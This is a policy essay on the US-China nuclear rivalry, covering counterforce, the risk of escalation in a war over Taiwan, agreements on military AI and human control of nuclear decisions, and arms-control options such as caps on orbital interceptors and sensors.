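John Culver, a former CIA analyst who contributed to the same volume as Walt, thinks leaders in both countries exaggerate the threat. The Chinese Communist Party describes the United States as a violent country that wants to overthrow it, and uses that description to justify its monopoly on power. Parts of this view go back to Mao and the Korean War, long before today's rivalry, so Culver thinks it partly serves a domestic purpose. But he also thinks China's leaders increasingly believe it. In the United States, Republicans and Democrats compete to sound tougher on China, and neither party gains much by proposing a compromise.

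Ideology can make compromise harder still. Walt points out that if Americans think only liberal governments are legitimate, Chinese leaders have good reason to suspect that Washington wants to replace them. Mearsheimer thinks ideology matters little, and that China would compete just as hard if it were a democracy.

In the 1980s the Communist Party also ruled China, but the United States treated China as a partner against the Soviet Union. A difference in political systems is therefore not enough to produce a rivalry, which supports part of Mearsheimer's argument. Changes of leader fit the timing better, since Xi took power in 2012 and Trump in 2017. But Biden, who had long supported engagement, kept most of Trump's approach, which suggests that by 2021 a new president was not enough to bring back the old policy.

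Friendlier relations between Xi and Trump in 2026 can probably preserve a tariff truce, but so far they have done little about technology, where officials in both countries worry about long-term power. Xi gave Trump a rare airport welcome in Shenzhen, and Trump said there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Yet the Treasury and State departments, whose heads sat beside Trump at the meeting, had helped draft the chip limits announced days earlier. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says Beijing sees divisions within the Trump administration as a cause of the new limits.

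### What other pairs of countries suggest

Being able to destroy a country's nuclear weapons does not make that country a rival. The United States could threaten the nuclear forces of Britain and France, which each rely mainly on four missile submarines and may have only one at sea. A surprise attack on their ports could destroy most of either force. Yet the United States does not compete with them, and Britain draws its missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy.

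One weakness of this comparison is that Britain and France are also democracies and allies under American protection, and any of these differences might explain the calm. China in the 1980s is a better test because it tolerated its vulnerability to American weapons even though it was neither a democracy nor a formal ally.

In both cases, vulnerability mattered little without hostility. Nuclear vulnerability can therefore deepen the hostility between the United States and China, but it's hard to see how it could be the original source.

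The United States and the Soviet Union were already rivals over Germany and Eastern Europe before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so neither mutual vulnerability nor the fear of losing it explains how the Cold War began. The rivalry also ended while each country still had thousands of warheads and accurate missiles that could target the other's silos. Soviet policy had changed, and then the Soviet Union itself broke up. The rivalry's end therefore fits explanations based on either power or domestic politics. The two countries traded too little to show whether heavy trade would have restrained them.

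India and China have a serious rivalry despite trading more than $100 billion of goods a year. In 2020 their soldiers fought hand to hand on the disputed border, and at least 24 died. Neither country has anything like the American ability to find and destroy missiles, so their rivalry has not needed advanced counterforce to sustain it.

Nuclear competition between India and China, however, has been milder than the US-Soviet race. India's arsenal is less than half the size of China's, and India has not tried hard to catch up. This is consistent with the idea that counterforce affects how rivals compete in nuclear weapons more than whether they are rivals. The evidence is only suggestive, because China builds its arsenal mainly with the United States in mind and India also has to deter Pakistan. India and China also share a long land border, which gives them a reason to quarrel that China and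 the United States lack.

Mearsheimer's theory has difficulty explaining relations between Britain and the United States. In 1895 the American secretary of state told Britain that the United States was practically sovereign in the Americas. Britain largely accepted this over the following decade, and the two countries became close partners. Mearsheimer could reply that Britain had a more dangerous rival nearby in Germany. That is plausible, but it means a leading power can sometimes decide to live with a rising one.

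### How a war over Taiwan could look like a disarming attack

Whatever started the rivalry, a conventional war could make China's nuclear fears immediately dangerous. Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, argues that the United States might threaten China's nuclear forces while trying only to win a conventional war. This could lead China to use nuclear weapons early, which Glaser and Fetter also fear.

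The danger arises because some of China's conventional and nuclear forces share equipment and bases. The DF-26 missile, which can reach Guam, can carry either kind of warhead, and crews can reportedly swap them quickly. American commanders would want to destroy its launchers because conventional DF-26s can hit American bases and ships. Suppose China has 200 launchers and intends to use 40 for nuclear missiles. If the United States destroyed 60 percent of the launchers without knowing which were nuclear, it would destroy 24 of the nuclear ones on average. If AI helped it find and destroy 90 percent, that average would rise to 36.

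The same thing could happen at sea. China uses the same coastal radio transmitters to communicate with its attack submarines and its missile submarines. Destroying a transmitter would help the US Navy in a conventional battle but would also stop Beijing from sending orders to part of its nuclear force. Sinking the attack submarines would leave the missile submarines without escorts. On land, American aircraft might destroy radars and air defences to reach conventional missiles, and so open a path to nuclear ones.

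Each of these attacks has an ordinary military purpose, but Chinese leaders would see them together and might have little reliable information, because American forces try to blind their opponents early in a war. In her testimony, Talmadge suggests that China might then destroy the air bases that most threatened its arsenal, or explode a weapon over an empty area as a warning.

Most of China's intercontinental missiles are far from Taiwan, and Leveringhaus (2017), in *Article Review 85*, notes Talmadge's finding that even intense conventional operations would probably not threaten them directly. Talmadge does not claim that China would be close to disarmed, so the argument depends heavily on what Chinese leaders would believe. Leveringhaus considers this its weakest part, because the Chinese views Talmadge cites are at least a decade old and come from strategists, not from Xi or those around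 him.

Talmadge's historical evidence is a crisis in 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards. Chinese leaders at first dismissed Moscow's nuclear threats, then became convinced three times that an attack was imminent. They suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing was carrying nuclear weapons. China put its primitive nuclear force on alert before it agreed to talks. The episode shows how quickly a government's fears can change, but Leveringhaus points out that China was then in the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution and its relations with Moscow had collapsed.

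Others doubt that the war would begin as Talmadge expects. A reply published by Arcanum argues that the two sides would fight a maritime campaign, without an immediate full-scale American assault on the mainland, and that nuclear use is extremely unlikely. That restraint would remove much of the danger to China's land-based missiles but less of the danger to its missile submarines, because a maritime campaign would still involve hunting the attack submarines that protect them.

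Chinese strategists are also more cautious about nuclear weapons than Talmadge's scenario might suggest. Cunningham and Fravel (2019) found in *Dangerous Confidence?* that these strategists doubt anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, which should discourage their leaders from using even a few weapons. But they are confident that a conventional war would stay conventional, which could make them less worried about starting one. American decision-makers are more confident that they could keep a nuclear war limited. Cunningham and Fravel conclude that these opposing beliefs make escalation more likely.

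### Does counterforce cause the rivalry or make it more dangerous?

Talmadge's scenario starts with a war over Taiwan. Without such a war, the United States would have no reason to bomb DF-26 bases or sink China's attack submarines. The political dispute creates the risk of nuclear escalation, and counterforce increases it.

Nuclear fear can still spread into other parts of the relationship, including China's trade with American allies. When the United States put a missile-defence system in South Korea to guard against the North, Beijing objected fiercely. Talmadge thinks this partly reflected a worry that the system could help stop the few missiles that survived an American attack on China. In 2017 China restricted tour groups to South Korea and closed many stores belonging to Lotte, which had provided the land for the system.

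Counterforce did not start the rivalry, but it can prolong it. China's efforts to protect its missiles also alarm Washington, as Talmadge noted in 2019. American officials who already distrust Beijing can treat every new silo as evidence that they were right, which strengthens the case for more chip controls and closer ties with Taiwan.

If China and the United States could make their nuclear forces completely safe from attack, they would have less reason to build missiles, and a war over Taiwan would be less likely to become nuclear. But China would still claim Taiwan, the United States would still have allies along China's coast, and each would still worry about the other's economic and technological power. If they instead settled the dispute over Taiwan and left their nuclear forces unchanged, they would probably still compete in arms to some extent but no longer have their most likely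 reason for a war.

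## Can agreements limit the competition while the technology keeps improving?

Rivals can limit their weapons without first settling their disputes. In May 1972, while the United States was mining North Vietnam's harbours to keep out Soviet supplies, President Nixon flew to Moscow and signed two agreements on nuclear forces. The agreements limited weapons that each country could count by satellite, and the arms race continued in almost everything else. AI makes that problem worse because countries cannot count each other's software this way.

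### What the 1972 agreements limited

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites, reduced to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptors at each. It banned defences covering a country's whole territory and interceptors based in orbit, which are the most expensive part of Golden Dome. The other agreement, from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States could have about 1,050 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, with separate limits for submarines.

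Both governments had good reasons to sign. The Soviet Union was adding more than 200 land-based launchers a year, while the United States had stopped adding any in 1967, so Washington gave up little by accepting a freeze. The American lead in missile defence worried Soviet leaders, but Washington was agreeing to limit a system it did not expect to work very well, since more Soviet warheads could overwhelm it. The system was also expensive, and it had survived a Senate vote in 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie.

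The Soviet Union also waited to negotiate until it was stronger. In 1967 its premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American proposal to limit missile defences. Formal talks began in November 1969, and by then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in land-based launchers.

Each side used satellites to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with them. The ABM Treaty restricted large radars as well as interceptors, because a radar takes years to build and is easy to photograph. In 1983 American intelligence found one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet Union took six years to admit the violation, but the United States had known about it long before the radar could have been useful.

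SALT limited the number of launchers but not the number of warheads each could carry. The United States could therefore replace 550 of its older missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each, and increase the warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650 without breaking the agreement. Neither agreement limited accuracy, submarine hunting or computing, where, according to Green, Washington most wanted to compete.

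The agreements still achieved something, since neither country built a nationwide missile defence in the thirty years before the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, adds that cooperation between the superpowers supported the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. This precedent suggests that rivals can limit particular weapons, but that such limits may not stop them from seeking an advantage.

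### What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

The United States and China have never had a nuclear arms-control agreement, but they have made some promises about AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Axios described both a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

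The results of their November meeting in Shenzhen are less clear. Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. After returning to Washington, Treasury Secretary Bessent went further, claiming in a television interview that humans would always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such pledge in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how such a pledge would work. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*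 (2026) indicates that Trump and Xi also disagreed in public about wider rules.

Even a signed and detailed version of these promises would not address counterforce. Suppose American software located every Chinese missile truck, and the president discussed the results with advisers for a week before ordering a strike. The attack would break none of the promises, because humans would have made every decision. Chinese planners have reason to fear AI that helps a president find their missiles, whether a human or a machine gives the order to fire.

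The promises do address another danger, that a machine's mistake could start a war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was malfunctioning. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that developers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated attacks, because there is no large record of real ones, and that a government that trusted the system might remove the officers who could catch its errors.

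Keeping a person involved may also protect less than it seems to. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, describes an experiment in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Some missed events that the aid had failed to flag, and some followed its wrong advice despite having correct information in front of them.

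A promise not to use AI to look for nuclear weapons would be much more relevant to counterforce, but almost impossible to check. Each government would have to let the other examine the software its intelligence agencies use, and much of that software would have legitimate uses in conventional war.

### Would a more secure China use AI more safely?

Horowitz thinks a country's willingness to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces will depend mainly on its confidence that it could retaliate. A government has little to gain from an automated warning system that might fail if it trusts its missiles to survive, but it may accept a higher chance of error in return for speed if it expects to lose them in the first minutes of a war.

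He expects trust in any new military AI to go through three stages. At first people trust it too much, then accidents and disappointments make them trust it too little, and finally experience brings their trust into line with how well it works. The first stage is the most dangerous. If software is right 90 percent of the time and officers believe it is right 99.9 percent of the time, they will stop looking for its mistakes. A secure government can wait for years of testing before it relies on the software, while an insecure one may feel it can't.

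The evidence for this is suggestive. American officials have been unenthusiastic about putting AI into the core of their nuclear forces, and the Air Force chose to keep a crew on board the B-21 bomber for nuclear missions. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and has described an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, that could wait near an enemy's coast. The Soviet Union, where some officials doubted their second-strike capability, also built the semi-automatic Perimetr system.

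Russia does not fit this argument well, because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world. Horowitz attributes its interest in these weapons to its weak conventional forces, which make it rely more on nuclear ones. If that is right, securing a country's missiles would remove only part of the reason to want them. He also thinks authoritarian governments may like automation because they do not fully trust their soldiers and it lets them depend on fewer of them. Leninist governments such as China's may find this especially appealing, in his view. He accepts that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the matter.

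If the theory is even partly right, the United States has a selfish reason to let China feel secure. Americans are safer when China sees no need to build an automated warning system, because such a system could misidentify a satellite launch as an attack and trigger a nuclear strike on American cities.

Horowitz notes that a larger arsenal might reduce a country's need for the more dangerous uses of AI. A treaty that held China to 620 warheads while American sensors kept improving could therefore make Beijing more likely to automate its warning system or keep its missiles ready to fire. A limit on Chinese warheads would be safer if it came with limits on the American systems that threaten them.

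### Should Washington admit that it is vulnerable?

For years Chinese strategists have asked the United States to acknowledge publicly that the two countries are mutually vulnerable and will remain so, a step that would require no cuts in weapons. Santoro (2022) reports in *US-China Mutual Vulnerability* that they see this acknowledgment as the basis for everything else, including more openness about China's arsenal. Beijing wants to establish trust before dialogue, while Washington wants dialogue first. The two countries' main unofficial nuclear dialogue, which the Pacific Forum ran from 2004 to 2019, never resolved this disagreement.

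Many American strategists accept, privately and publicly, that the United States and China are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. In 2012 a State Department advisory board said this mutual vulnerability should be considered "a fact of life". But successive administrations have refused to confirm or deny it, partly for the reason Talmadge gives, that acknowledging it could embolden China. Santoro replies that acknowledging it would not mean claiming the two countries are equally vulnerable, since China has far fewer weapons.

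Santoro's volume includes opposing views on whether the statement would be worth making. Brad Roberts argues that vulnerability is inescapable and that accepting it would help the United States and its allies compete more effectively. Matthew Costlow thinks the drawbacks far outweigh the benefits. Lewis Dunn considers what Washington could ask for in return, which is probably the most useful approach, because China has long wanted the statement and that gives it bargaining value.

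A US statement accepting mutual vulnerability with China would constrain very little. A president could make it and still approve new tracking satellites, and a later president could withdraw it. Beijing could judge whether Washington meant it only by what the United States built, and the Golden Dome missile defence system would contradict it. The ABM Treaty was more convincing because both superpowers agreed not to build the defences that might have ended their vulnerability to each other.

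Private talks might achieve more than a declaration. Zhao (2022), in *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China*, worries about how the competition will change if China feels compelled to build forces for managing escalation during a war. China would then need weapons suited to limited use, in addition to forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. If private talks could persuade Chinese planners that a secure retaliatory force is enough, China might avoid this second, more open-ended build-up.

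### What could the two countries do without a treaty?

Zhao sees little prospect of arms-control agreements in the foreseeable future. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao's September 2026 agenda, instead recommends that each government become more open about its forces, signal its intentions more clearly, restrain itself where it can and manage the disagreements that remain. It covers missile defence, outer space, the credibility of China's no-first-use promise and the danger that more countries in the region will acquire nuclear weapons.

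Each government sees its own strategy as a response to the other's aggression, so neither sees much reason to revise its plans. Chinese analysts usually ask whether a country would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats, and whether it plans to win a nuclear war. They believe both are true of the United States, and they take American talk of damage limitation as confirmation. American strategists assume that China, like any nuclear power, would threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a conventional war, so they discount its promise not to use them first.

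In an earlier report on missile defence, Zhao (2020) traced much of the dispute to ambiguity. China had been vague about what worried it and how it would respond, and the United States had been unclear about what its defences could do and what they were for. Some of the recommended remedies were steps that one country could take alone, which helps when neither will sign an agreement. For example, the United States could explain why a particular radar cannot track Chinese missiles, and it would not have to wait for China to publish anything in return.

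Transparency can correct mistaken fears, but some of China's fears are reasonable. If CSIS is right that only two or three Chinese intercontinental missiles might survive an American first strike, a candid account of American capabilities would worry Beijing more. Transparency helps most when a capability is weaker than the other side thinks. That may be true of AI today, since China's planners have to guess how good the software is. But the United States would be reluctant to reveal what its software can't find.

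Perry World House is looking for agreements on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons that both Beijing and different kinds of American leaders could accept. It starts from the premise that governments have found it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches missiles by itself, although they have not formally renounced one. The risks that are harder to address come from how armed forces fit AI into their training, doctrine and routines. Agreements on these risks would therefore mostly constrain procedures, such as how a military tests a warning system before relying on it.

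Procedures are difficult to verify, but Perry World House argues that AI's commercial origins offer one advantage. Companies have already published many of the standards and testing methods they use, so two governments could refer to them in an agreement without revealing secret programmes.

The project's other reason for optimism is that armed forces absorb new technology slowly. This applies better to nuclear command systems than to intelligence. An agency that already receives satellite pictures can install better software to search them without new bases, satellites or doctrine. The part of AI that matters most for counterforce is therefore probably the part armed forces can adopt fastest.

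Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. The original set rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea and gave the two navies a regular forum for complaints. A new version could cover drones and have each side explain where it uses autonomous systems and how they behave. Each side could largely check compliance itself, because a captain can see whether the other side's drone keeps its distance. China might object that safer encounters make it easier for American forces to operate near its coast.

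Unofficial talks also continue. In November 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative led a delegation of former senior American officials to Beijing, where they and Chinese counterparts discussed how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use (NTI, 2026). Preventing accidents is the easiest subject for cooperation because neither government gains from an accident. Such cooperation also leaves both free to keep improving their weapons.

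### Capping interceptors and sensors

Only limits on hardware would directly reduce the threat to China's missiles. According to Pimpale, a treaty could cap satellite constellations, interceptors, and the computing power a country uses for military research with AI.

Interceptors in orbit are the best candidate for such a limit. In the design that the Congressional Budget Office costed, 7,800 interceptors could engage only ten targets at once. If coverage grows in proportion to numbers, a cap of 780 would let the United States engage one target at a time, which offers some protection against a single North Korean missile and almost none against a Chinese salvo. To engage ten, the United States would have to launch about 7,000 more interceptors. China could see the launches in time to respond, much as the United States had time to respond to the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk.

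A limit on interceptors in orbit might require inspections before launch to distinguish them from other satellites. The United States might also object that its defences have other purposes. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Managing the Impact of Missile Defense on U.S.-China Strategic Stability* notes that the spread of missile technologies, including hypersonic ones, is changing how both countries think about missile defence. The limit would avoid much of the US objection because it would not cover the ships and batteries that protect American bases in Asia.

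Sensors are much harder to limit. A radar satellite that can follow a missile truck can also follow a tank or a convoy of refugees, and it looks the same in each case. A cap on the number of satellites would not stop better software from making each one more effective, just as a cap on missiles did not stop the Minuteman III from carrying extra warheads. Suppose a treaty halved the number of radar satellites, and improved software then halved the number of sightings needed to follow a truck. Tracking would be about as good as before, without any violation of the treaty.

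Limits on computing power would be similarly hard to verify, because nobody outside a data centre can tell what its chips are computing. The hardware guarantees mentioned earlier might eventually help, but both governments would first have to trust chips that could report on their activities.

Verification can also endanger the forces it is meant to protect. A well-hidden missile truck is safe from attack but hard to count. The 1991 START treaty dealt with this by letting each side ask the other to display mobile launchers in the open at their bases. A country with thousands of warheads could tolerate that, but an inspection that revealed how China hides its trucks could provide the examples needed to train American search software. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Perry World House cites, argue that arms control is rare largely because the monitoring that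 would make an agreement trustworthy can also make a country less safe.

The locations of China's silos are already known, but satellites can't easily show which ones hold missiles. The Arms Control Association reports that American intelligence thinks China has loaded about a third of its new silos. Inspectors could check that figure without learning anything about the missiles China carries on trucks.

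### Who would sign?

Pimpale objects to all such limits because the country leading in AI has no incentive to accept them. If American AI is on course to make interceptors cheap and Chinese missiles easy to find, a treaty would deprive the United States of an advantage and make China safer. He thinks arms control has worked only when it burdened both sides about equally.

The ABM Treaty is a partial precedent for limiting a competition while the technology keeps improving. The United States led in missile defence in 1972 but signed because it doubted the defences would work and because it obtained a freeze on Soviet launchers in return. A leading country can have a reason to sign when it is unsure how much its lead is worth. The United States now leads China in AI by a matter of months, so it can't be confident that it will still lead in the 2030s. An American president who thought there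 was a fair chance that China would catch up might value a treaty as insurance.

The incentive would disappear if the lead became large and obvious, so Pimpale's objection is a good reason to expect negotiations to get harder with time. But early negotiations are difficult too, because governments like to keep their options open while they are still learning what a technology can do, as Perry World House notes, and because it is hard to draft limits on a weapon that doesn't exist yet. The best time to limit orbital interceptors is probably after engineers understand what the interceptors can do and before the United States has thousands of them.

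China has different reasons to refuse. Its force is much smaller, and most simple limits would either preserve that difference or require deep American cuts. A freeze at January 2026 levels would leave the United States with 3,700 usable warheads and China with 620. An equal ceiling of 1,000 would force the United States to give up 2,700 while allowing China to add 380, and Washington would be very unlikely to agree to that unless Russia joined. An equal ceiling at the American level would let China expand its stockpile to about six times its current size.

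Zhao reported in 2024 that Chinese officials also wanted the two countries to stabilise their relationship before taking up nuclear issues. That July, China suspended official arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. In November 2026 it was still resisting a three-way treaty, despite a trade truce and repeated meetings between Trump and Xi that year. The size of China's nuclear force therefore seems to be at least as big an obstacle as the political climate. If China is following the Soviet example, it may become willing to talk once its build-up is further along.

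Before Trump, Xi and Putin were due to meet in Shenzhen, several analysts suggested how they might begin limiting the competition. Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, saw a chance to start work on a trilateral agreement. The Trump administration wanted to discuss "denuclearization", and Williams (2026), in *Trilateral "Denuclearization"*, advised it to use the talks to promote transparency and lay the groundwork for arms control. NTI (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment*, suggested a more modest goal, saying that clear instructions to begin expert dialogues would be a significant result.

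A bargain between the United States and China might be easier if it did not try to make their arsenals equal. The 1972 US-Soviet agreements exchanged limits on different weapons, and a modern version could cap American interceptors in orbit in return for a cap on Chinese silos that hold missiles. The United States would give up weapons it has not yet deployed, and China would give up some of the missiles that are easiest to hit. To keep China confident that it could retaliate, the bargain would have to leave it free to build decoys, tunnels and quieter submarines, which make its force harder to destroy without adding warheads.
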